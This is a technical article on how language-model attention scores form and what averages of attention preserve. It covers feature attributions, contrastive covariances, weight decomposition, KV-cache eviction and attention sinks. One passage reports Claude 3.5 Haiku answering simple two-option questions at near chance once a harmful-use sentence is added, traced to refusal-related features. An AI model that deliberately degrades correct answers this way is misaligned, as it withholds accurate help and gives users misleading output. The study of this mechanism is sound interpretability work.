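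If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", two separate interactions raise the score for "Sue". "Mary" features at the query interact with "token after 'Mary'" features at the key, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on each side interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. A head that compared queries and keys along only one direction couldn't produce this pattern, because each term would be a query number times a key number. If the two matching terms were both 3, the two cross terms would have to multiply to 9, so they couldn't both be weak. The head must therefore make at least two comparisons and add the results. Other terms also contribute, including one between the query-side bias and name features, which is a general tendency to attend to names.

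The same pair of features can raise the score in one head and lower it in another. Haiku answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information moves from "banana" to the colour word, but through different heads. Banana–yellow pairs raise the scores in what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lower them in discordance heads, and banana–red pairs do the opposite. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and injecting a "red" one at the query shifted attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "yes" to "no". An attribution graph that adds all the heads together would hide this difference.

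For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the relevant heads match "correct answer" features at the right option with features at the end of the prompt that are active when a multiple-choice answer is due. The query-side bias also interacts with "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers by default. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the right option, in some cases also injecting them on a wrong one, and report that the model's choices confirmed the mechanism. They couldn't fully trace where the "correct answer" features came from, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

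### When the terms cancel

A score can also be unremarkable because large terms of opposite sign cancel. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Haiku 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested the user would use the answer to do harm. With that sentence added, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases and still interacted positively with the query. But "harm detection" features at the key now interacted negatively with a "refuse and redirect" feature at the query, and the two options ended up with similar scores.

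Goel and colleagues found that this negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random feature pairs in the same kind of head. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Suppressing "harm detection" on the right option didn't reliably help, and some error terms also interacted with the refusal feature, so the explanation is incomplete.

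A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, disputes how general the "correct answer" mechanism is. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting activations at the options' positions, so in general no feature there can mark the right option. Yet some Llama 3 models exceed 90% accuracy whether the options come before or after the question. For three combinations of model and question type, the post lists the heads responsible for 80% of the direct effect on the right answer, and the lists are nearly identical for the two orders.

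This is good evidence that those models don't rely on "correct answer" features alone. It is weaker evidence that they don't use those features when the question comes first, because the same heads could match different features in each format, as the post acknowledges. QK attributions for both formats in a single model would settle this better than another list of heads.

### A score is not a weight

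Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attributions explain scores but not weights. They can compute the attributions at every position, including the negative terms, but they have to find the important competing positions by hand. The following table shows an invented example with three key positions, where each score has three terms.

| Key position | Name term | Aunt/uncle term | Key-side bias term | Score | Weight |
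|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.80 |
| "Tom" | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.18 |
| "visiting" | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.02 |

The largest part of Sally's score is the bias term, which comes from the query's interaction with the constant b at the key. Position encoding aside, this term is the same at every position, so it doesn't affect the weights. Removing the name term everywhere would reduce Sally's weight to 0.69. Removing the aunt/uncle term would reduce it to 0.47, even though that term is smaller, because nothing would then separate "Sally" from "Tom". It would be better to subtract each term's average over the other positions before sorting the terms. For "Sally", this gives 1.5 for the aunt/uncle term, 1.0 for the name term and 0 for the bias.

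Attributions for individual examples also don't establish a general rule for when a head attends. Anthropic used HeadVis to study a head that attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head attends this way for every year from 1000 to 1999. Trying different years in a fixed prompt showed that it attends strongly only up to 1986.

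### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

It is also possible to start with a suspected reason and look for it in the queries and keys, without a dictionary of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this in four steps:

1. For each query q, take a key k⁺ that matches it in the property of interest and a key k⁻ that doesn't, keeping everything else the same.
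2. Average the d_k × d_k table of products q kᵀ over many examples, once for the matched keys (C⁺) and once for the mismatched keys (C⁻).
3. Subtract to get ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Whatever doesn't depend on the property cancels.
4. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes ΔC as a sum of paired directions, one in query space and one in key space, each with a strength called its singular value.

They estimate how many dimensions the property occupies by counting the singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares.

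Suppose d_k = 2, and the first coordinate of every query and key encodes property A as +1 or −1, while the second encodes an independent property B the same way. The top left entry is 1 in C⁺, where query and key agree on A, and −1 in C⁻, where they disagree. The other entries cancel or average to zero. ΔC therefore has a 2 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, and its only nonzero singular value corresponds to the first coordinate.

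Lee and colleagues checked the method on a task with known answers. They gave a single attention head 16 positions, each with a vector of 32 numbers that encoded two hidden variables, of r₁ and r₂ dimensions, and one of ten labels. Another vector used different random matrices to encode the hidden variables of one position. The head had to attend to that position and output its label. They varied r₁ and r₂ from 2 to 6 for heads of dimension 8, and from 4 to 12 for heads of dimension 16. The heads reached 99% accuracy, except for those of dimension 8 with continuous hidden variables, which reached only about 85%.

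As long as r₁ + r₂ was smaller than the head dimension, the method recovered both ranks. Lee and colleagues then swapped the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered directions. Swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention from the original position to the new one, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. (This comparison is only informative when the variables leave some room in the head, since otherwise even a random swap exchanges nearly the whole key.)

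When the two variables didn't fit in a head, it packed them into shared directions (superposition). Parts of one variable in the query then interacted with parts of the other in the key, and the method no longer recovered the true ranks. A score in such a head includes accidental matches between unrelated properties, so it can't be cleanly divided into one share per property. A milder problem was that even heads with enough room split each variable into independent coordinates, rather than using it as the single unit the researchers had defined.

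Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Both models have heads that, given a list of items and a category, attend to the items in that category. In Llama, ΔC had rank 1 for each of five categories, including fruits and vehicles. Swapping the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from one category to another far more than a random swap did. The shift was not complete, so these heads also use something else.

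Lee and colleagues' other test used prompts that put nine objects in lettered boxes and then asked which box held one of them. If the jam and its box are the second pair listed, a head can find the box by order, as the one in the second pair, or by word, as the one that goes with "jam". To isolate order, they shuffled the pairs while always asking about the same object. To isolate the word, they matched each prompt with a copy that put a different object in the same box and asked about the new object.

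In the Llama heads studied, order usually took up two or three dimensions and the word nine or ten. Swapping either component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Projecting the query onto the two sets of directions also splits each score into an order part, a word part and an unexplained remainder. If the two sets overlap, the shares depend on which one comes first. In one example, the order part and the word part favoured two different wrong boxes, errors that are easy to miss in the attention weights.

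### Splitting the weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the query and key matrices themselves. They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts u vᵀ. A part reads how far the residual stream points along v and adds a corresponding multiple of u to the query or key. The score then becomes another sum over pairs:

sᵢⱼ = (1/√d_k) Σ_c Σ_c′ (xᵢ · v_c) (u_c · R u_c′) (v_c′ · xⱼ)

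Here c runs over the query parts, c′ runs over the key parts, and R is the rotation that position encoding applies for the distance between i and j. The middle factor therefore shows how a pair's effect changes with distance.

A matrix can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways. The training procedure looks for a split in which each input needs only a few parts. A second network predicts which parts an input needs. The procedure then removes or weakens the others, both at random and in the combinations that change the model's output most, and penalises any change in that output.

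Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One of its attention layers ended up with 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use, so 720 pairs account for its scores, apart from a remainder that training keeps small. One query part matters at 96.7% of tokens and is involved in at least two behaviours. It raises the scores of recent tokens when paired with a key part that is active almost everywhere, and the scores of boundaries further back when paired with one that responds to punctuation and line breaks. Removing this query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect.

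Another query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with two key parts, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it", so both pairs can contribute to the same score in the phrase "it is". The comparison is crude, since a verb sometimes attends strongly to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability. With only the parts that the second network marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training compute. Larger models are harder to decompose. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each part to a feature, so that the part is active only when the feature is. They tested how coherent the parts were by giving a language model four texts in which a part was active and one intruder. For a feed-forward matrix in Gemma-2-2B,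 the language model found the intruder 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. They also decomposed an attention output matrix from Qwen-3-8B, but that matrix affects what heads write, not where they attend.

### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What people specify beforehand | What they interpret afterwards | What stays unexplained |
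|---|---|---|---|
| QK attributions | How to train the dictionary of features | Pairs of features | Error terms |
| Contrastive covariance | The property, and prompts that vary it alone | The size and geometry of the recovered subspace | The part of the score outside that subspace |
| Parameter decomposition | The maximum number of parts and the training penalties | Pairs of rank-one parts | Performance lost when only the "necessary" parts remain |

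Contrastive covariance can only find reasons that someone has already thought of, but its output is already labeled. The other two methods can find unexpected reasons, which people or language models then have to label from examples.

Decomposing W_Qᵀ W_K into singular vectors requires neither prompts nor training. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues that these vectors correspond to features. In *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) weakened the three strongest directions in the middle-layer heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes images. A measure of how often it mentioned absent objects fell from 31.4 to 28.6, compared with 31.3 when they weakened random directions. The improvement was much smaller in two other models. The experiment shows that the strongest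 directions affect how often the Qwen model mentions absent objects, but not what those directions represent.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to learn matching query and key features from attention patterns without naming any properties first. Each feature used one query direction and one key direction. They struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features, and a group of about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspected that one direction per feature was too restrictive. Lee and colleagues' box experiments fit that suspicion, since matching by word took nine or ten dimensions.

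## What survives when attention is averaged over positions?

Feature pairs and subspaces explain the score of one query-key pair at a time. A column total or a mean weight by distance combines thousands of query-key pairs and keeps only part of what distinguishes them. A short calculation shows exactly which part an average of scores keeps. The answer is less simple for an average of weights, because the weights are computed by applying a softmax to the scores.

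### Splitting the score into four terms

Take one head and one text, and ignore the causal mask and position encoding for now. Let q̄ be the mean of all the queries and k̄ the mean of all the keys. Every query and key is then its mean plus a deviation:

qᵢ = q̄ + aᵢ  and  kⱼ = k̄ + bⱼ

The deviations aᵢ add up to zero over the text, and so do the bⱼ. Multiplying out the dot product gives

sᵢⱼ = (q̄·k̄ + aᵢ·k̄ + q̄·bⱼ + aᵢ·bⱼ) / √d_k

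| Term | Name | Depends on | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| q̄·k̄ | Baseline | Neither position | None |
| aᵢ·k̄ | Query shift | The query | None |
| q̄·bⱼ | Shared preference | The key | Favours or disfavours key j for every query |
| aᵢ·bⱼ | Specific match | Both | Favours or disfavours key j for query i in particular |

The baseline and the query shift add the same number to every score in a row, so the softmax discards them.

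Averaging over queries removes every term that contains aᵢ, and averaging over keys removes every term that contains bⱼ. The grand mean of all the scores is therefore the baseline, q̄·k̄/√d_k. Two heads with identical attention patterns can have average scores of 10 and −10. A row mean consists of the baseline and the query shift, so it is just as uninformative about the pattern. A column mean consists of the baseline and the shared preference. Differences between column means affect the weights, but they don't include the specific match, which has averaged out.

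For example, let the queries be (3, 1) and (1, 3) and the keys (3, 1) and (1, 1). The mean query is (2, 2) and the mean key is (2, 1). Before the division by √2, the dot products split as follows.

| Pair | Dot product | Baseline | Query shift | Shared preference | Specific match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, key 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Query 1, key 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Query 2, key 1 | 6 | 6 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
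| Query 2, key 2 | 4 | 6 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The column means are 8 and 4, so key 1 scores 4 higher than key 2 on average. The gap is 6 for query 1 and 2 for query 2. The baseline is the largest term, but it doesn't affect either row of weights.

Statisticians call this kind of split a two-way analysis of variance, and researchers can use it to check how much the column means capture before relying on them. In the example, the shared preference has a variance of 4 and the specific match a variance of 1, so the column means capture 80% of the score variation that affects the softmax. The figure would be close to zero in a head that mainly matches particular queries to particular keys.

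The discarded terms can be large in real models. *SageAttention* (2024), a method for computing attention with 8-bit numbers, relies on the observation that each token's key is a large bias shared by all tokens plus a small signal of its own. It subtracts the mean key before rounding, which makes the rounding more accurate and doesn't change the attention weights. *SageBwd* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to training. Subtracting the mean query as well would remove the shared preference, so *SageBwd* has to add that term back.

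The two terms that survive the softmax can direct attention to quite different places. In *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2020) derived the same split for attention between image pixels and trained segmentation networks with only one of the two terms. With only the specific match, 63.5% of the attention went to pixels in the same category as the query pixel, compared with 25.9% for random attention. With only the shared preference, 46.0% went to pixels near object boundaries, compared with 13.5% for random attention.

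When Yin and colleagues trained a network with both terms and separated them afterwards, these shares were only 31.8% and 17.2%. They blame the softmax, which turns the sum of the two terms into a product. If one factor is close to zero, the other gets almost no gradient, so training barely changes it. The shared preference is therefore easy to compute for any head, but it may not have a clear meaning.

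### Three patterns with the same column means

The clearest way to see the loss is to compare three heads on a text of two tokens, again without a mask. (The softmax can't produce an exact 0 or 1, but large differences in scores come very close.)

| | Attend to self | Attend to the other | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Second row | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Column means | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
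| Mean entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Variance within each column | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean weight at distance 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The shared preference is zero in all three heads, so they have the same column means. Entropy and column variance distinguish the uniform head from the other two, but they can't separate "self" from "other" because they measure how unevenly a head spreads its weight, not where the weight goes. Mean weight by distance distinguishes all three.

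Averaging by distance also loses information. Suppose two heads process "ice cream melts". In the first, "ice" and "cream" attend to each other, and "melts" attends to itself. In the second, "cream" and "melts" attend to each other, and "ice" attends to itself. Both heads have column means of a third, zero entropy, equal column variances and the same mean weight at every distance, so these four summaries can't show which words each head connects.

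### A real case: the correct letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found all three behaviours when they studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. Some of the heads that directly affected the answer attended from the end of the prompt to the correct letter. Others attended about equally to all four letters, and others attended mostly to one letter, whichever answer was correct.

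If each letter is correct equally often, averaging over prompts would give a correct-letter head about the same weight on all four letters. It would look like one of the uniform heads, although it does something much more useful. A head that favours the same letter on every prompt would keep its pattern.

For the correct-letter heads, Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries at the end of 1,024 prompts and the keys at the letters. They subtracted the dataset means and looked at the four terms separately, with 256 prompts for each correct letter. In every head, only the specific match identified the correct letter. They suspect that the mean query picks out letters in general from the rest of the prompt, since these heads attend to little besides the letters.

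This may not hold for every model. Kamath and colleagues found a query-side bias towards "correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This bias is shared across queries, so a column mean would retain some of its effect.

The specific match in Chinchilla was fairly simple. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variance in the centred queries and keys, and attention computed from those three directions worked as well as the full version. Three makes sense because four points with their mean removed span at most three dimensions, and the keys for the four letters did form a tetrahedron. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the directions encoded "nth item in a list". But when they relabelled the options with random capital letters, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's prediction loss, so the directions must partly encode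 the letters A to D themselves.

### Averaging before or after the softmax

Column totals add up attention weights after the softmax, and averaging the scores before the softmax would give a different result. Suppose one query's scores for two keys are (4, 0) and another's are (0, 0). Averaging the scores gives (2, 0), and the softmax then gives the first key a weight of 0.88. Applying the softmax first gives the first key weights of 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74. If the 4 becomes an 8, the 0.88 rises to 0.98 but the 0.74 rises only to 0.75, because one query's weight on a key can't exceed 1.

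Averaging the logarithms of the weights is the same as averaging the scores, apart from a constant shared by all keys. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) starts with a single query, for which the log-weights minus their average over the keys are exactly (kⱼ − k̄)·q/√d_k. Averaging this over the queries gives the shared preference.

An average of the weights themselves also retains a trace of the specific match. Suppose there are three keys. Key 1 scores 4 for half of the queries and −4 for the other half, while keys 2 and 3 always score 0. All three average scores are 0, so averaging before the softmax gives each key a weight of a third. Averaging after the softmax gives key 1 a weight of 0.49 and the others 0.26 each, because half of the queries give key 1 nearly all their attention and the other half can't offset this with negative weights.

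In general, keys whose scores vary more across queries gain from averaging after the softmax. If the queries are normally distributed with covariance Σ, and the mean key has been subtracted, the average exponentiated score of key j is

exp( q̄·bⱼ/√d_k + bⱼᵀΣbⱼ/(2d_k) )

The first part is the shared preference, and the second is half the variance of the specific match. The formula omits the division by the row's total, so it is only a guide to the average weight. *Bulk-edge sticking beyond the Perron mode in Gaussian softmax attention* (2026) works out the case where the query coordinates are independent and standard normal. The average then depends only on the key's length. It is 1.65 for a key of length √d_k and 7.39 for a key twice as long, although both keys have an average score of zero. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) makes the same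 point for general covariances, where keys aligned with the directions in which queries vary most receive more attention on average.

A high column mean can come from many queries that favour a key slightly or from a few that favour it strongly. The variance within the column helps distinguish these cases. *TesseraKV* (2026) uses the covariance of the queries to estimate how the scores of pairs of keys vary together. In three models, including Muse Glimmer 30B, these estimates agreed better with the measured covariances than plain dot products of the keys did, with correlations 0.13 to 0.20 higher on average.

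An average may be enough to decide which tokens to keep in a key-value cache. *Expected Attention* (2025) predicts each key's average future attention from the distribution of the queries. In texts of 5,000 tokens, predictions based on the first 1,000 tokens' queries correlated strongly with the observed attention. When the method discarded half of the cache, Qwen3-8B scored 50.1 on a benchmark of long-text tasks, compared with 48.6 for the full cache and 46.3 for SnapKV, which relies on the last few queries. With 90% of the cache discarded, Expected Attention scored 39.7 and SnapKV scored 34.6. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* also reports that a single direction in key space closely approximates the importance of tokens to many future queries. But choosing tokens for a cache only requires a ranking of the keys, which is much less information than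 which query attends to which key.

A mean can also be the wrong choice when a few queries matter a lot. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) saves computation by choosing which blocks of keys each group of queries attends to. Ranking the blocks by their highest score from any query worked better than ranking them by their mean score, because a block that scores high for only one query can have a low mean. *PSA* (2025), which applies a similar idea to video models, found little difference between the two methods. The maximum was slightly better for blocks of 64 or 128 tokens, and the mean did about as well for blocks of 32, probably because queries in smaller blocks are more alike and averaging them loses less information.

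### What the causal mask changes

The baseline and the query shift still cancel under a causal mask, because they remain constant over the unmasked part of each row. However, query deviations can remain in the column means, because key j is visible only to queries from position j onwards, and the deviations of those queries needn't add up to zero.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a head's scores are all 0 for the first query and all 10 for the second. Both keys have the same score for each query. But the unmasked scores average 5 in the first column, which contains 0 and 10, and 10 in the second, which contains only a 10. The gap comes entirely from the query shift, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

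Averaging over a block of the table with no masked entries avoids this problem. For example, to compare the first 100 keys, one can use only the queries from position 100 onwards, since each can attend to all 100 keys. The four-term split then holds exactly for that block, with the means taken over the same queries and keys. Averages of weights need the same restriction, because the mask also biases column totals towards early positions.

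### What rotary encoding changes

Rotary encoding complicates this more seriously. It rotates the coordinates of each query and key in pairs, and some pairs turn faster than others from one position to the next. The four-term split still holds if the means are computed from the rotated vectors, but the fast pairs then point in all directions across positions and largely cancel out of the mean.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism*, calculated how much is lost. If a pair turns by an angle θ per position and its content stays the same, averaging over a block of B positions multiplies its length by

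λ = |sin(Bθ/2) / (B sin(θ/2))|

When vectors are averaged over blocks of B = 128 positions, a coordinate pair that turns by 1 radian per position keeps 1.5% of its length, and one that turns by 0.01 radians keeps 93%. In Qwen3-8B, averaging the queries over blocks of this size shrank the fastest-turning coordinates, about 30 of the 128, from a typical size of roughly 1.0 to 0.1. Since the fast pairs encode short distances, the averaged vectors carry almost no information about patterns such as attending to the previous token.

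Averaging before the rotation avoids this. *KV-COBRA* (2026), a paper that presents a method for compressing keys and values, notes that the covariance of a head's keys is the same at every position before the rotation but not after it. Its method and all the alternatives it tested worked better on unrotated keys.

But if the means come from before the rotation, the baseline no longer cancels. The mean query and mean key turn relative to each other as the distance Δ between the positions changes, so their contribution to the score becomes a curve:

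s(Δ) = (1/√d_k) Σ_f |q̄_f| |k̄_f| cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

Here f indexes the pairs of coordinates, ω_f is the speed at which pair f rotates, and φ_f is the angle between the mean query and the mean key in that pair. A term that had no effect without rotation now makes the head attend more to tokens at certain distances.

*TriAttention* (2026) tested how well this curve predicts real scores. It measured how tightly the queries cluster by dividing the length of the mean query by the mean length of the queries, which gives 1 if they are all identical. In Qwen3-8B, this ratio was above 0.95 in about 90% of heads, whether the text was mathematics, code or chat. The correlation between the curve and the actual scores, at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, averaged more than 0.5 across the heads of each of three models.

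At a ratio of 0.95, queries that all have the same length still typically deviate from their mean by 31% of that length. A correlation of 0.5 also leaves most of the variance in the scores unexplained, so the curve describes a head's typical behaviour better than its behaviour on a given word.

In some heads, attention depends almost entirely on distance. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched three models for heads that give an average weight of at least 0.1 to the position a fixed distance back. They call this average a "slash score", although it comes from weights. In the heads that favoured distances below 5, nearly all the queries or nearly all the keys pointed in one direction before rotation. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the text with random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their average weight at the distance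 they favoured. However, a head that just meets the 0.1 threshold may send 90% of its attention elsewhere, and its mean weight by distance doesn't show where.

### Averaging over texts instead

Averaging over many texts while keeping the positions fixed preserves a different part of the score. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the residual stream vector at position t of text c into four parts:

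h = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid

μ is the mean over all texts and positions. pos_t is the mean at position t over all texts, minus μ, and ctx_c is the mean of text c over all its positions, minus μ. The rest is the residual, which includes information about the particular token. Grouping the last two parts together as "content" and leaving out μ, they write each attention score as the sum of a position–position term, two mixed terms and a content–content term.

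Averaging the scores for a fixed pair of positions over all the texts leaves the position–position term unchanged and removes the mixed terms. The content–content term can have a nonzero average, because both positions belong to the same text and often share a topic.

In the open language models GPT-2 and BLOOM, this split separated heads that can look similar in an attention plot. The position–position term dominated in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the content–content term dominated in heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy. An average over texts would therefore keep much of the first group's attention pattern and lose most of the second's, because the copies are in different places in each text.

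Song and Zhong report that leaving out μ makes little difference to the interpretation. This follows from the algebra only when μ is on the key side. On the query side, μ produces a preference among keys that all queries share, and the softmax keeps it. In one test, Song and Zhong checked whether the position–position term is highest at the current position, and they put μ back because this made it true more often. More than 43% of GPT-2's heads passed for over 80% of positions.

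The method also extracts a smaller position part from models that use rotary encoding. On the same collection of web text, the position part's size relative to the whole centred representation was 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its input, whereas Llama 2 rotates the queries and keys inside each head, so much of the effect of position on Llama 2's attention scores never appears in the residual stream.

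We can also average attention by word instead of by position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) estimates the average attention from one type of token to another. To handle repeated words, it assumes that five copies of a word attract five times as much attention as one. This is nearly right when the amounts are small. If one copy gets 1% of the attention, five identical copies get a total of 4.8%. But if one copy gets 50%, five copies get 83%, because the weights in a row can't add up to more than 1.

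## Why do the first positions collect so much attention?

In most language models, the first position or the first few have the largest column totals, regardless of the text. This is partly because the causal mask lets more queries attend to early positions and leaves the earliest queries with few positions to attend to. Models also learn to send a large share of their attention to the first position, even when thousands of others are available. A simple correction removes the mask's effect, but the learned effect is harder to deal with.

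### The counting effect

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, so query i gives a weight of 1/i to each of the i positions it can attend to. In a text of 8 tokens, position 1 receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 = 2.72, while position 8 receives only 0.125, from itself.

Dividing each position's total by the number of queries that can see it narrows the gap, but position 1 still averages 0.34 and the last position 0.125. The average for position 1 includes weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 from the first three queries, which can see at most three positions. Comparing each weight from the query at position i with 1/i, the weight under an even split, removes this bias.

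| Position | Column total | Total ÷ eligible queries | Average of weight ÷ (1/i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

The correction can change a ranking. The three-token pattern used earlier to define the summaries has column totals of 2.37, 0.45 and 0.19. Comparing each weight with 1/i and averaging gives 1.50, 0.47 and 0.56, so the third position overtakes the second. (The figure for the third position comes from a single query, so it would be unreliable in practice.)

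Distance profiles have the same problem. Only queries from position d + 1 onwards have a position d places back, so the average for a long distance leaves out the early queries, whose weights are large. In the 8-token text, the head that attends equally to all available positions has a mean weight of 0.25 at distance 1 and 0.125 at distance 7, which looks like a bias towards nearby tokens. Using the same set of queries for every distance avoids this.

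### What counting does to a cache

*Compactor* reports that the key-value cache for a 100,000-token prompt takes 26 GB in Qwen-2.5 32B. Memory-saving methods therefore keep only a fixed number of tokens. Many of these methods rank tokens by the attention they have received so far, on the assumption that tokens that received little attention from past queries will contribute little to future outputs.

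H2O's column totals favour early positions. *AhaKV* proves this for independent random queries and keys, the same assumption that justifies dividing scores by √d_k. Under this assumption, all the weights in row i have the same expected value, 1/i. Positions j and j + 1 therefore receive equal expected attention from every query that can attend to both. Query j can attend to position j but not to position j + 1, so the expected total for position j is higher by 1/j. Trained heads violate the independence assumption, so the proof gives only a baseline to compare them with.

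In a text of 3,600 tokens, this baseline is 8.8 for position 1, 0.88 for position 1,500 and 0.0003 for the last position. *AhaKV* plotted the totals for one head of a LLaMA2 model on a text of this length. The totals fell with position, and H2O discarded most of the tokens past position 1,500. *AhaKV* describes this as losing nearly half of the context.

To reduce this bias, *AhaKV* sums only the most recent rows. With the last three rows of the 8-token example, positions 1 to 6 all get 0.43, position 7 gets 0.27 and position 8 gets 0.125. The bias now affects only the newest tokens, which H2O keeps anyway. *AhaKV* also sharpens each row so that its expected entropy equals log k, where k is the number of tokens the cache can hold. It calculates how much to sharpen using the formula log n − σ²/2 from the entropy discussion above. With 3,600 tokens and room for 900, the scores must have a standard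 deviation of about 1.67.

Recent rows have their own bias because they show only what the latest queries attended to. *Compactor* points out that recent rows work well if those queries include the user's question, but that the last few tokens of a document are no better a guide than any others if the question comes later. *Compactor*'s unmasked column sums, computed one block of text at a time, avoid the counting effect, since a head that spreads its attention evenly gives every position a total of exactly 1. However, nearly half of the weights in the sum run from earlier queries to later keys, and the model never uses those weights.

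### The attention sink

The counting effect is far too weak to explain the totals at position 1. Qiu and colleagues found that a 15-billion-parameter model sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token, averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer (reported in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). In a text of 4,096 tokens, a 46.7% share gives a column total of about 1,900, while the counting effect alone would give 8.9.

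Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. The survey reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

One criterion in the survey counts a token as a sink if its column total is more than τ times the average column total, with τ as high as 1,000. The average is always 1, because n rows that each add up to 1 fill n columns, so the criterion simply requires a column total above τ. With τ = 1,000, no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can qualify.

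Sinks also occur after the first positions, and in models without a causal mask. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, many heads attend to the markers that open and separate passages. Vision transformers have sinks at uninformative background patches. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports sinks at language tags and punctuation in NLLB-200, a translation model. Removing the first position from an analysis therefore doesn't always remove the sinks.

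### How a sink forms

Three papers from 2026 trace how the first token becomes a sink in Llama and Qwen models, starting with the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a fixed linear function of its own vector. Later positions average the values of several tokens, which cancels some of their variation.

In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in Llama-2-7B. When they prevented a token about ten places into the text from attending to any earlier token, it became a new sink. It also became a sink when they increased how far its attention output deviated from the average. Multiplying the whole output vector by the same factor did not make the token a sink, so the size of the vector alone can't be the cause.

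The next step takes place in an early feed-forward block, which in Llama 2 7B is in the second layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that a few coordinates of this block's output grow with the square of the input's component along one particular direction in the residual stream. A vector that lines up with that direction can therefore get values in the thousands, called massive activations. The early attention layers move the first token's vector towards this direction almost regardless of the token. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves and so resemble a first token.

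Massive activations persist because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and most layers add far smaller amounts. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

Before the next attention layer, the model rescales each vector to a standard length. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (2, −1, 1000, 3) and (−3, 2, 1000, −1), rescaling both to length 2 gives (0.004, −0.002, 2.000, 0.006) and (−0.006, 0.004, 2.000, −0.002). The two vectors are now nearly identical, although they had little in common apart from the large coordinate.

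The key matrix therefore gives the first positions nearly identical keys in every prompt. In some heads, most queries point towards this constant key, which creates an attention sink. In the four-term split of the score, the sink has a very large shared preference, which remains after averaging over queries. In other heads, queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention varies with the text.

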